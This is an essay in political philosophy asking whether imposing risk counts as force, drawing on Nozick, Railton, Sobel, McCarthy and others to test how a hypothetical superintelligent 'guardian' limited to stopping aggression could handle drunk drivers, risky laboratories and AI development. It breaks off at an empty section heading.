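# Does imposing a risk count as force? Dangerous acts under a superintelligence that forbids aggression

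## What would a superintelligence that forbids force do, and why is risk the hard case?

A guardian is a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person or institution, with the power and duty to stop force and fraud, such as attacks, robbery and cheating, and no wider mandate. Nobody has built one, but writers on AI have discussed roughly similar systems since at least 2001. The idea resembles an older picture of government, the night-watchman state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* describes this as a state that protects people and their property with police, courts and an army and may do nothing more. The best-known modern defence of such a state is *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick. He was writing about governments, so any conclusions about a guardian have to be inferred from his theory.

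Such a narrow mandate is attractive because the builders would not have to settle how people ought to live. They would still have to decide what counts as force, which becomes difficult when an act endangers people but hurts nobody. For example, if a man drives through a village at twice the speed limit and hits no one, it is unclear whether he has used force on the villagers.

### Rights, boundaries and force

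The theory behind the night-watchman state starts from negative rights, which are rights that other people not do certain things to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* uses the example of scratching your own nose. You have no duty to refrain from it, and others have an enforceable duty not to interfere, but nobody has to help you. Similarly, a right against assault does not include a right to be guarded from it. Nozick and his anarchist opponents agreed that people have to acquire protection through some special arrangement, usually a contract. If so, a guardian's duty to protect people would have to come from an agreement or from its builders.

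Nozick pictures these rights as a line around each person in "moral space", and a boundary crossing is an act that enters the area inside the line. A thief who takes your bicycle crosses your boundary, but a rival shopkeeper who takes all your customers by charging less does not, even though losing them may cost you a hundred times more. Nozick says explicitly that an act can leave others worse off without raising the question of a ban, which arises only if the act crosses somebody's boundary.

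Consent changes whether an act is wrong, even when the act is physically the same. Two boxers who agree to a match each give up the right not to be punched in the nose while it lasts, so a punch that would be assault in the street wrongs no one.

Aggression, or force, is a boundary crossing that the victim did not consent to and that is not a defence against another such crossing. A mugger who knocks a man down commits aggression, but the man does not if he knocks the mugger down to get free. The definition depends heavily on what rights people have, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that aggression seems to need a prior and independent account of those rights. If one man drags another out of a house, we can't tell which of them is the aggressor until we know whose house it is.

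Nozick also limits how much force a defender may use. He writes H for the harm an attack threatens and r, a number from 0 to 1, for the attacker's degree of responsibility. The maximum is f(H) + r × H, where f(H) is at least as large as H and grows with it. The second term lets a defender use some of the punishment the attacker deserves in advance, and any later punishment is reduced by that amount. A separate rule forbids using more force than the attack makes necessary. When r is zero the first term remains, so a person may defend himself against somebody who bears no blame. In one of Nozick's examples, a third party has thrown an innocent man down a well, and he will crush you at the bottom. Nozick thinks that a ban on aggression does not rule out force against him, although he admits to avoiding the question of how much. This matters for a guardian because many of the people who impose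 the largest risks on others mean no harm.

Risk is also awkward for the theory because Nozick treats rights as side constraints, or limits on what each agent may do, and rejects the alternative of minimising total violations. Under a side constraint, nobody may frame an innocent man to calm a mob, even if the mob will otherwise kill several people. A machine with orders to minimise total violations might frame him. In principle, that machine could handle risk quite easily by adding up the expected number of boundary crossings and choosing the course with the fewest. A guardian bound by side constraints must instead decide whether each act crosses a boundary, and neither yes nor no fits well when an act has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing one.

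### What the proposed guardians would stop

None of the published proposals is a guardian in quite the strict sense, and it is instructive where they depart from it.

The earliest of them is the "Sysop Scenario" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a benevolent superintelligence becomes the underlying operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky compares this with a future in which each new superintelligence founds its own community behind its own defences. Most of these communities will be decent, but eventually one will be bad. If attack is easier than defence, that community will absorb everyone who isn't protected by a superintelligence. If defence is easier, its rulers can torture their own inhabitants for ever because no outsider can break in. A single Sysop would remove both dangers. People could live under whatever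 local arrangements they liked, and the Sysop would step in when someone tried to create and abuse another sentient being or to absorb unwilling neighbours.

Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that such power need not be intrusive. Someone who disliked interference could use his own share of matter as he pleased and never notice the Sysop, unless he began reshaping that matter into a laser pointed at your home. That attempt would fail with an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky says the image sounds like a child's fantasy, but it is useful because it shows the Sysop acting before anyone's boundary has been crossed. The example is easy because the laser's aim leaves little doubt about its purpose. It gives no guidance on a man who builds an equally powerful laser to cut rock and is careless about where it points. Yudkowsky also did not want programmers to write the Sysop's role in as a fixed rule.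 He expected a friendly AI to adopt the role only if it predicted good results, so the Sysop's narrow conduct would rest on much wider aims.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny" entirely because of risk. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) argues that as technology advances, people can do more and more damage with less money, education and intelligence, and that humans will be less and less able to watch for it. Goertzel proposes a machine somewhat smarter than humans, with worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. It would keep things stable while people work out how to create something better, and would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. A later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents the nanny as a way to postpone or permanently prevent the singularity, the hypothetical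 point at which AI far beyond the human level transforms the world.

The nanny's mandate is far broader than a ban on force. It includes helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food and housing, and preventing technologies that would threaten the machine's ability to pursue its other goals. Such a system could close a laboratory without determining whether the laboratory was committing aggression. This breadth avoids the problem of defining force, but it gives the machine a say in nearly everything. Goertzel admits that the idea offends his own temperament but defends it as a practical necessity, much like government. Others doubt that a nanny would be easier to build than a friendly AI. According to *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry on the idea, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making one safe would require solving most of the same problems.

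The proposal closest to Nozick is a forum post, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which applies the minimal state to geopolitics. The artificial superintelligence (ASI) would stop countries from invading one another and would stop large-scale bioterrorism. To protect its position, it would also block rival superintelligences, and it would watch the world as closely as these jobs required. It would leave one-off murders to ordinary states. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would first tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If the warning failed, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people.

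Even here the mandate extends beyond force, because the author would have the system block extortion between states. The example is an American threat to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal, which is ugly but involves no force. The examples of catastrophe are genocide and a terrorist releasing a virus, and in both somebody intends the deaths. A virus that escapes from a well-meaning laboratory can kill as many people but is much harder to describe as an attack. For unclear cases, the author suggests a court-like body, or instructing the system to simulate a panel of people and follow the agreement they would reach.

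One reader commented on the post that "preventing the initiation of violence" is hard to define rigorously. The reader asked whether trespassing or squatting is violence, and whether Beijing would be invading Taiwan if it sent police officers there to arrest people. The reader also doubted that simple rules without loopholes could describe international politics at all. The examples don't support so strong a conclusion, since courts manage tolerably well with rules full of loopholes. But the examples do show how much a guardian would need to know about who holds which rights. Risk adds a further difficulty, because two people can agree about who has rights over a house or a body and still disagree about whether a small chance of destroying it is already violence.

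### Punishing, forbidding and preventing

A drunk gets into his car. The authorities can wait and, if he hits someone, punish him and make him compensate the victim. They can ban drunk driving, so that he faces a penalty whether or not he hits anyone. Or they can fit the car with a lock that keeps it from starting. Human governments rely mostly on penalties because physical prevention is expensive and requires being in the right place. A guardian could do all three, and writers who say it would "stop" force do not always make clear which they mean.

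Punishment after the harm protects people mainly by deterring offenders, and Nozick gives a formula for when that deterrence looks weak. Let p be the chance of catching the offender, G his gain from the act, C the compensation he would owe, D the distress of arrest and trial, and E the expense of catching and trying him. Deterrence looks weak whenever p × (C + D + E) is less than (1 − p) × G. With a one-in-ten chance of capture and a gain of $1,000, C + D + E would have to reach $9,000 for the two sides to be equal. A guardian that caught everyone would raise p to 1 and reduce the right-hand side to zero, which would deter a thief who weighs his gain against the penalty. Certain capture would do much less to deter a researcher who sincerely believes that the accident will not happen, or a terrorist who expects to die in the attack, and no payment could compensate the people they killed.

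Nozick says that a system forbids an act if it imposes a penalty for doing it in addition to any compensation to the victims. If the penalty is for the dangerous act itself, the system can impose it before anyone is harmed, but the agent can still choose to disobey and risk the penalty. Physical prevention removes that choice. The Sysop's error message is an example of prevention, while the night-watchman first warns Russia and then physically stops it within a single episode.

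What the guardian has to justify depends on which of these tools it uses. Punishment presupposes some degree of responsibility, while defence, on Nozick's account, does not, so it may be right to stop an act that it would be wrong to punish. Mistaken prevention may also be harder to prove than mistaken punishment. Evidence may later clear a man whom a court wrongly punished, but if a guardian disables a harmless machine, the owner may have no way to prove the error, because no accident occurs whether or not the guardian was right.

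Nozick considers the question of timing in a human setting, where a private agency protects its clients and a few independents living alongside it enforce their own rights. If an independent sets out to punish a client for some wrong, he may be entitled to do so or he may have the wrong man, and the client could be dead before anyone finds out. Nozick asks whether one must "wait to act until afterwards." He answers that some probability of wrongful punishment, short of certainty, would be high enough to justify stopping the independent while the agency looks into the facts. He spends most of a chapter on how high that probability must be and what the agency then owes the person it stopped.

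### The dilemma

If an act counts as force only once it injures someone, a superintelligence that forbids force could not act against an engineered virus released from a building until the first person fell ill. Waiting for the first injury in a mugging leaves one person hurt, but with something that copies itself, or a weapon that can destroy a city at once, it may then be too late to prevent the rest. Ordinary self-defence is already less strict, since a woman may shoot back at a man who is firing at her even if his next bullet would have missed. But if a chance of injury is enough to justify her response, someone has to decide how small that chance can be.

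If instead any chance of harm is enough, then every car journey counts as force, and so does lighting a wood fire or keeping a large dog. Nozick notes that mining and running trains put passers-by at risk, and he thinks it needlessly strict to ban every act in a collection merely because the collection as a whole is dangerous. Human police would fail to enforce a rule against all risk, but a guardian might manage it, and would then be prohibiting most of ordinary life.

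A guardian could count an act as force when its chance of causing a boundary crossing exceeds some threshold t. If t is just short of certainty, the guardian again acts too late, and if t is zero, it again stops nearly everything. The rule "do not use force" gives no reason to choose any particular value in between. Probability alone also seems the wrong thing to measure, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bruise would get the same verdict as a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people, which amounts to a million deaths on average. The guardian could multiply the chance by the size of the harm, but it would then be comparing totals across different people, the kind of comparison that side constraints were supposed to rule out.

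Three cases illustrate different parts of this problem. A reckless driver imposes a risk that insurers can estimate fairly well and that other drivers impose in a milder form every day. A laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which may make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, puts millions of people at risk without their consent, though the work could help protect them. An AI developer trains a system that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance of either.

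## Can strict rights over person and property handle risk at all?

The problem may go deeper than the choice of a threshold. In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Railton (1985) argues that it does for Lockean theories such as Nozick's, which follow the English philosopher John Locke in starting from each person's natural rights over his own body and property. Lockeans have a reputation for leaving business alone, but Railton argues that applying their theory strictly to pollution would restrict much of what they wanted to leave free. He also argues that the theory may be too lenient about dangers that happen to end well.

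Under strict rights, the guardian's dilemma becomes a question about what violates a right. If any physical effect on a person or his property violates his rights unless he has agreed to it, his neighbour may not light a fire whose smoke reaches him, because a strict right can't be overridden for somebody else's comfort. If only actual damage violates a right, a man who keeps dynamite in the cellar of a block of flats wrongs nobody as long as it doesn't explode.

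Railton looks for a modified theory that avoids both results. He says in his introduction that these modifications generally raise more problems than they solve and leave a theory with much less intuitive appeal than the original. He concludes that Lockean theory, classical or revised, may be unable to strike the right balance. Railton was writing about morality and pollution, so applying his argument to a guardian is an inference.

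### If every unwanted effect counts

Badhwar's *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?* quotes Railton's example of a gardener who sprays his lettuce with insecticide. The insecticide drifts next door, where the neighbour breathes it and develops a nervous disorder. On Railton's reading, the gardener has wrongfully crossed a boundary even if he could not have foreseen the result, because Lockeans recognise an "objective obligation not to cross a boundary, intentionally or otherwise."

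The same reasoning applies to effects less serious than a nervous disorder. The IEA's *Libertarianism and pollution*, an article from a British free-market think tank, gives the examples of a passing car that puts particles into people's lungs, a garage band that makes their eardrums vibrate and a computer that sends electromagnetic radiation into their bodies. Counting risks adds even more acts to the list. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* considers a person who makes toast and so gives somebody else a chance, perhaps one in billions, of dying in a fire. If people have a right against every imposed risk, nobody may make toast. This is the paralysis problem, the objection that such a right would forbid almost every ordinary act.

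Badhwar, a philosopher sympathetic to self-ownership, thinks Railton has misdescribed the obligation. It is hard to see how anyone can have a duty to avoid something she doesn't know she is doing. Such a duty makes sense for Railton, who judges acts by their results, but a rights theorist normally requires intention, negligence or at least a foreseeable effect. If the wind blows a man into your house, he isn't guilty of home invasion. Badhwar also argues that a right nobody can exercise without violating someone else's rights is not a right, so small and unavoidable intrusions can't count as violations.

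Her first argument seems to clear the gardener. It helps less with everyday risk, because a driver knows that his exhaust reaches other people and that cars sometimes kill. The second argument covers the driver, but it shows only that rights must leave room for ordinary life, not how much. Badhwar cites an English case of 1862, *Bamford v. Turnley*, in which the court allowed neighbours to burn leaves and empty cesspools as part of the common and necessary use of land. She adds that new technology or scientific knowledge can turn what people regarded as an annoyance into a harm. If so, a guardian could not tell which acts to forbid by looking at boundaries alone. It would also have to know what people commonly and necessarily do.

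Like Nozick, Badhwar allows people to defend themselves against someone who is not to blame. She compares this to protection against a tornado, which violates nobody's rights. A guardian could therefore stop the gardener without calling him an aggressor. But the guardian's mandate would then cover dangers that are not aggression, and its builders would need a reason to exclude tornadoes and diseases.

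### An itch and a kidney

The philosopher David Sobel, who credits Railton with pioneering the argument, develops this side of Railton's dilemma most fully. In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (2012), he imagines a pollutant that comes from driving cars, flying planes, mowing lawns and making toasters. Its only effect is to make people itch once a year, in proportion to how much of it lands on their skin, and even the worst itch is only annoying.

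Suppose a pollutant makes people's skin itch. If people own their skin, whoever puts the pollutant there without permission infringes their rights. Libertarians have traditionally held that the strength of a right does not depend on how much the infringement hurts. So a man may refuse to give up a spare kidney, or to pay a tax, without first proving that he would miss it. But then causing one itch requires as much social good to justify it as taking one kidney does, and the pollutant causes many itches. Most industry and transport would probably have to stop, and perhaps most uses of fire.

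A libertarian might reply that the ordinary idea of property doesn't cover a yearly itch. Sobel answers that the ordinary idea also allows some taxation to help the poor, which the same libertarian calls a violation. The libertarian can't appeal to the ordinary idea in one case and reject it in the other.

Nozick saw the danger and wrote that banning all such acts "would ill fit a picture of a free society." Sobel finds this reaction revealing because it makes sense only if liberty also means having a wide range of things one may actually do. If liberty were only the freedom to do what violates nobody's rights, banning every violation would take no liberty away. Libertarians usually expect the two kinds of liberty to go together, but in the itch case people keep the second and lose the first. If a guardian's builders promised to forbid force and "leave everything else free," they would be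 relying on the same expectation.

Sobel argues in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* that a theory will treat grave matters too lightly or trivial ones too seriously if it covers much of morality with a single principle and holds that an act either fully has the forbidden feature or lacks it completely. Self-ownership theories treat trivial matters too seriously because they hold that no boundary crossing is too small to count and that every infringement needs the same amount of good to justify it. For Nozick, that may mean nothing less than averting a catastrophe. Together, these commitments imply that a pilot infringes your rights if his plane has a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling on you, and that you may not throw a stick for your dog because it might hit somebody you haven't seen.

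The blog post *Sobel's New Argument Against Self-Ownership* illustrates the problem with a shop that leaks a little oil into a neighbour's water. The neighbour may not notice the oil, may see or taste it without ill effect, or may become slightly sick. These are different wrongs, if the first is a wrong at all, but under an unmodified self-ownership principle they are equally wrong. The post suggests that a libertarian could distinguish them by appealing to other virtues, such as benevolence. That might help a shopkeeper decide how to behave, but it would be of little use to a guardian, which has no authority to enforce benevolence.

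### If only damage counts: the sleeper

The simplest view that permits making toast is that a risk violates nobody's rights unless it leads to harm. Sobel rejects this because it doesn't address the itch, which is an actual effect and not a risk, and because it makes it surprisingly hard to object to Russian roulette.

In a thought experiment, a man goes into his housemate's room while she is asleep. He puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at her head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. He goes back to bed and never does it again. She doesn't wake up and never finds out. Philosophers call this a pure risk because it never turns into harm.

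Nearly everyone thinks he wronged her, but it is hard to say what he did to her. He did not frighten her. If she had found out the next morning, she might have bought a lock or moved house, but those harms would have come from finding out, and she never did. He trespassed by entering her room, but he would also have trespassed by coming in to borrow a book. If he had aimed from his own side of an open window, there would have been no trespass, only a one-in-six chance of death that is now over.

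Somebody who believes that only damage counts can accept the conclusion and say that the gunman did nothing to her. But then it is hard to say what anyone may do while he is holding the gun. Suppose a friend sees him from the doorway and knocks him down. In five cases out of six the friend has used force on a man who was not going to hurt anybody, and she can't tell which case she is in. One could defend her by saying she acted on a reasonable belief about the danger. But that defence relies on the risk, which on this view doesn't matter until it causes damage.

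Railton thinks this leniency should especially trouble Lockeans who see rights as expressing Kantian respect for persons, the idea that nobody is a mere instrument for other people's purposes. After all, the man staked his housemate's life on a game just as much if the chamber was empty as if it was loaded.

Another answer is that the risk itself made her worse off. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, borrows a measure from decision theory that multiplies each possible harm by its probability. By this measure, a 0.1 chance of a ten-unit harm is as bad as a certain one-unit harm. If death is a harm of size D, the man imposed a burden of D/6 on the sleeper. The measure is useful for comparing risks, but it measures her prospects at the moment he pulled the trigger. The life she went on to lead was no different from the one she would have led had he stayed in bed, so it remains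 puzzling why the lowered prospect should matter to her.

Perhaps, then, the roulette player wronged the sleeper without harming her, which is the philosopher Aaron Lercher's view. In *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, Lercher (2007) argues that a teacher who strokes a student's arm violates her rights without harming her. He also argues that a doctor may violate a patient's rights without the patient knowing, for example by injecting an unconscious Christian Scientist whose religion forbids the drug. So neither the absence of harm nor the sleeper's ignorance shows that her rights are intact. These examples help, but the teacher and the doctor both touch someone, and nothing touched the sleeper. Lercher therefore needs a separate right to condemn the roulette player, and he proposes a right against risks that others impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally.

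Lercher tests the idea of a right against negligent risk on Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, whose residents found in 1978 that they were living almost on top of toxic waste from the Hooker Chemical Corporation. It is still unclear whether the waste made any of them ill. Some writers, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, concluded that the residents had panicked and that nobody had wronged them. Lercher thinks most people feel that the residents were wronged, and that a right against negligent risk explains this feeling in a way that harm cannot. In 1994 a federal judge found the company negligent in handling the waste and selling the land, some of which became the site of a school.

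### Repairing the theory

If the sleeper has a right against risk, that right must have some limit, or it would also forbid making toast. Sobel considers four obvious repairs to the self-ownership view and thinks only one has much promise.

A libertarian could say that an act infringes a right only when the harm, or the expected harm, exceeds some minimum. Nozick had already rejected this because his tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying a $10,000 car has an expected cost of one cent, the same as the stolen penny. If the theft violates a right, it is hard to give a principled reason why the risk doesn't. Sobel finds this argument persuasive.

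Another option is to limit the right to certain kinds of crossing, such as those the agent intends or foresees, or those that use the victim as a means. Sobel rejects this too. A right against intended harm does not protect anyone from a drunk driver, who intends only to get home. If the right extends to foreseen effects, it again covers car exhaust and the itch.

Sobel also rejects the repair he attributes to Nozick, which permits people to cross a boundary if they fully compensate its owner.

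He favours repairing the theory by accepting that some infringements need much more good to justify them than others. You may take someone's tennis racket without asking if that is the only way to save Joe's life, but you may not take her kidney for the same purpose, though both acts infringe her rights. This is still a theory of rights and does not simply add up benefits, since it could forbid imposing a harm of size N on one person to spare others a harm of 5N.

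If small infringements are easy to justify, the state may sometimes take money from people who will hardly miss it and give it to people in serious need, which libertarians will find unwelcome. Someone also has to decide how serious each infringement is. Sobel argues that using an objective scale, which ignores how much the owner minds, would mean abandoning the idea that she is in charge of what she owns. But if the seriousness depends on how much she minds, a person who cares little about her religious freedom has only weak protection for it. Sobel accepts the repair with these consequences, and he thinks they show that self-ownership never supported the strict conclusions people drew from it.

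McCarthy had already applied much the same idea to risk. He defends what he calls the Risk Thesis, that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. He points out that this thesis leads to paralysis only if rights are absolute. Suppose you are on holiday and I will die without a little of a drug that you have plenty of. I may take it, but I owe you compensation, and the best explanation of why I owe it is that I infringed a right you still had. McCarthy takes this argument from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who suggests that infringing a right is permissible when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder.

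Combined with McCarthy's way of measuring the burden of a risk, this gives a sliding scale. Everyday risks need very little good to justify them, so the pleasure or usefulness of the activity is enough. Speeding normally fails the test, but it may pass if the driver is taking a critically injured person to hospital. Exposing somebody to high levels of radiation would normally fail however much good it did.

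McCarthy himself raises a difficult objection. A man's Sunday drive gives Jones, who lives near the road, a one-in-a-million chance of death. The man would get equal pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a gun that had a million chambers and one bullet. The risk and the benefit are the same, but many people would allow only the drive. McCarthy replies that the difference probably lies in the man's intentions, which a theory of rights can include as a further factor. This is plausible, but it means that the size of the risk and the value of the act are no longer enough to decide whether the act is permissible.

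The theory gives sensible verdicts on most of these cases. But a guardian that applied it would lose much of what made a narrow mandate attractive, because it would have to judge how much good an activity does to decide whether a driver or a chemist may carry on. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* is more pessimistic than McCarthy. It examines two ways to avoid paralysis, a threshold and a scheme of non-absolute rights that always generate duties to compensate, and finds serious practical problems with both. It concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

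### Threats and accidents

Libertarians had a version of this argument among themselves over the non-aggression principle, which says that it is always wrong to initiate physical violence, or the threat of it, against another person or his property. This principle is closer to a guardian's instructions than any other in the debate.

Zwolinski, in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, argues that the principle takes an all-or-nothing approach to risk. It clearly forbids shooting someone in the head. Zwolinski asks whether it also forbids loading one bullet into a six-shot revolver, spinning the cylinder and pulling the trigger at someone's head, and whether the answer changes with five bullets. Ordinary activities also impose risks, since drivers may have heart attacks and planes may crash into the towns they fly over. Most people judge whether a risk is acceptable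 by how likely and how large the harm is, how important the activity is, and whether a safer alternative exists at a reasonable cost. Under an absolute ban on aggression, none of these factors count. Zwolinski concludes that either all risks are permissible until they cause harm or none are.

In *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, the libertarian writer George H. Smith replied that the revolver is the wrong example. A man who points a gun at your head is threatening you, he says, and you may defend yourself against a threat at once. The number of bullets is irrelevant, and you could respond even if the gun turned out to be empty. He treats accidents as a separate category. On the ordinary risks that Zwolinski mentions, Smith says that people who don't want the risks of driving should not drive, and that people who fear a plane crashing into their house should move, since they don't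 own the airspace above it.

Smith answers part of the charge. Zwolinski said only two rules were possible, but Smith supplies a third, which forbids deliberate threats from the moment they begin, before any injury. This rule probably covers the sleeper, who perceived no threat, because Smith's test is whether a reasonable person would interpret the act as a threat, and anyone watching would have. It also explains why a gun with a million chambers seems worse than a Sunday drive.

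Smith's answer on driving and planes is much weaker. The advice "Don't drive" does nothing to protect a child walking beside the road. Telling people to move puts the whole burden on those exposed to the danger, and the owner of the dynamite in the cellar could tell his neighbours the same thing. Owning the airspace does not address the worry that the plane will leave it. Smith also gives no way to distinguish a careful driver from one who goes through a village at twice the speed limit, because neither is threatening anybody. His view of accidental risk is therefore still all-or-nothing, and it permits all such risk. A guardian built on his reply would stop a gunman immediately, but the reply gives it no reason to interfere with a careless laboratory until the virus is out.

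Negligence is the obvious way to fill this gap, and both Badhwar and Lercher count it among the ways of violating rights. A negligent driver threatens nobody, but he isn't merely unlucky either. Lercher, however, treats negligence as more basic than rights and leaves its analysis for elsewhere, saying only that we have to look to social rules for the criteria. To decide whether a laboratory is negligent, we would normally ask how likely an accident is, how many people it could kill, how valuable the research is and what safer methods would cost. These are almost exactly the considerations that Zwolinski said the non-aggression principle leaves out, so a guardian that counted negligent risks as force would have to look beyond that principle to weigh them.

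## How did Nozick decide which risky acts may be forbidden, and who must be paid?

Nozick doubted that anyone could find a principled way to set the probability at which imposing a risk starts to violate rights. In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he therefore asks what people may do about a dangerous act and who should bear the burden. A ban burdens the person who has to stop, and allowing the act burdens the people it endangers. In either case, a payment can shift part of the burden to somebody else.

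Nozick begins with acts that certainly cross a boundary. He asks why anyone should forbid such an act if the person who does it pays for the damage, and then why people shouldn't forbid every crossing that the victim has not agreed to. Neither extreme satisfies him, so he looks for a position on risky acts between them.

### Why paying afterwards is not enough

Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than he would have been without the act. Nozick adds that the victim must take reasonable care to limit his losses. If a man floods his neighbour's cellar and the neighbour leaves his books in the water for a week, the man owes only what a prudent neighbour would have lost.

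If the law let people take anything as long as they paid full compensation, the taker would get all the gain from the exchange. Say you own a bicycle that you wouldn't sell for less than $300, and a stranger would pay up to $500 for it. If he has to ask, you will probably settle on a price in between, and both of you will gain. If he can simply take it, he pays you $300 and keeps the whole $200 gain. Nozick knows of no acceptable theory of a fair price, but he sees no reason why the taker should always get the price that is best for him. He calls the price the two people would have negotiated "market compensation", and he thinks the best way to discover it is to let them negotiate.

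Nozick rejects the distinction that would let people pay afterwards for side effects, such as factory smoke on a neighbour's land, but not for using the land to make something. Somewhere to put smoke is also a useful resource, and its owner could charge for it.

His other main argument is about fear. A man hears that somebody slipped outside a house, broke an arm and collected $2,000. He thinks $2,000 is well worth a broken arm. Then a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises him $2,000 if he does. The man would probably spend the month jumping at noises. If the stranger had said that he might take the man's car and pay for all the inconvenience, the man would not be afraid.

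An attacker could pay his victim for the injury and even for the fear that preceded it. But nobody would pay the many other people who were afraid but never attacked. No particular attacker caused their fear, which comes from living under a system that permits attacks. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding crossings that people would fear even if they knew they would be fully compensated.

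Nozick considers two ways around this argument. Attackers could pay their victims to keep quiet, but people who knew they lived under such a system could no longer estimate their own danger. An attacker could instead announce his plans and pay everyone the announcement frightened. Almost nobody could afford that, and people would still worry about announcements they had missed, though Nozick admits that this worry may be too weak to justify a ban.

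The argument seems to cover the sleeping housemate in the roulette case, although Nozick does not discuss her. She felt no fear, but other people would be afraid to sleep if they knew their housemates could lawfully do the same to them. A guardian could therefore forbid a pure risk even if it finds no effect on the person exposed. The argument explains why a society would want the ban, but not really why the gunman wronged *her*.

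Nozick finds the fear puzzling. If you know that you will end up no worse off, it is unclear what you fear. The puzzle remains even if the attacker pays an extra $500 and uses a machine that can do no more than break your arm. He suggests that people fear parts of an event, such as the pain, and not the event as a whole. He also wonders whether people who grew up among random assaults would get used to them. If they would, fear would be a rather shallow reason for the ban.

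Fear is also a poor measure of danger, because people can be terrified of something harmless and calm about something deadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* raises the question of whether there is any right against fear at all. Nozick partly answers it, since he would not let fear alone justify banning an act that crosses no boundary. This answer works well for assault but less well for risk, because people disagree about whether a risky act crosses a boundary.

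Nozick gives other reasons not to rely on payment. It treats people as means and lets others disrupt their plans. Some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and a person can't be sure in advance of being able to afford compensation. The last two reasons matter most when an accident could kill many people.

### When nobody can ask first

A society could instead forbid every boundary crossing without prior consent. Nozick thinks that punishing all of them, including accidents, would make life very insecure, since people could be punished despite good intentions. Even a person who knows that he may cross a boundary can't always ask first, because he may be unable to reach the victim or may know that his act will affect somebody without knowing whom. A driver is in roughly this position, because he can't get permission from a pedestrian he has not yet met.

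In other cases, asking for consent is possible but very difficult or expensive. Nozick's examples include a man who has entered a monastery for six months under a vow of silence, and an act whose victim could be identified only by surveying the whole population. He thinks it would be arbitrary to treat these cases quite differently from those in which consent is impossible.

The most efficient rule would permit any act that people don't fear whenever getting their agreement first would cost even slightly more than compensating them afterwards. Nozick rejects this rule because a small saving doesn't outweigh his objections to crossing people's boundaries without consent and then paying them. He thinks the act should bring great benefits, but admits that "great enough" is of little help unless society has some way to decide what qualifies. He doesn't solve this problem, so a guardian following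 his theory would need somebody to supply the missing rule.

Philosophers use "cross and compensate" for the general policy of letting people cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation. Sobel attributes this policy to Nozick as a repair to self-ownership and then rejects it. According to a published reply to Sobel, Nozick had already moved away from it for much the same reasons: both men worry that it ignores consent and lets other people keep interrupting the life a person has chosen. The reply quotes Nozick's statement that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means." It concedes that he never rejected the policy completely, since he left open whether somebody could find an acceptable version.

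On this reading, Nozick adopted the principle of compensation because he wanted a narrower rule that would avoid the problem of consent, though according to the reply he failed. His text supports this reading fairly well. Cross and compensate is easy to confuse with the principle of compensation because both involve payment. Under the first, a driver pays the pedestrian he injures, whereas under the second, the people who ban him from driving pay him.

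### Three ways to treat a risky act

For an act that might cross a boundary, Nozick sets out three options:

- People may forbid the act and punish it, even if nobody is hurt or the agent offers to pay.
- People may permit the act if the agent compensates everyone whose boundary he actually crosses.
- People may permit the act if the agent compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not he crosses their boundaries.

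Suppose a factory gives each of 1,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an injury that would cost $50,000 to compensate. If the factory pays only the injured, it will pay one person $50,000 in an average year. If it pays every neighbour for the expected harm, each gets $50 a year, and the total is again $50,000.

People can turn either kind of payment into the other. The neighbours could put their $50 payments into a fund for whoever is injured. If the factory pays only the injured, each neighbour could sell a company the right to any future payout, for at most $50. Nozick suggests such sales for deaths, because money paid to a dead man's estate does him no good, but he can enjoy the proceeds of a sale while he is alive. His death is still uncompensated, but Nozick thinks people might find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory beforehand.

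Paying everyone exposed makes most sense if the risk itself crosses a boundary, perhaps because it frightens people. In a footnote, Nozick asks whether the agent could hand out tranquillisers instead. He thinks paying everyone exposed would be fairer than simply letting people impose normal risks on one another, as the legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested, but enormously expensive to run. Someone would have to identify the risks each person imposes on every other person and put a price on each. A guardian might do the bookkeeping cheaply, but it would still need a way to set the prices.

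Both payment options assume that the agent has money. If a man with no savings or insurance causes a $50,000 injury, the victim may get nothing, and Nozick asks why some people should bear the costs of others' freedom. But if the authorities forbid the man to act because he couldn't pay, they may punish him for something that never hurts anyone. Nozick makes the remark about a "free society" that Sobel found revealing in this passage, while considering a ban on all risky acts whose agents couldn't cover the damage.

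If a risk is large enough, even the rich are in the position of the uninsured man. No company could compensate for a million deaths, and an insurer that promised to do so probably couldn't pay either. A guardian that required proof of ability to pay would therefore forbid every act with any chance of such a disaster, unless it also ignored very small chances.

### The driver who must be paid

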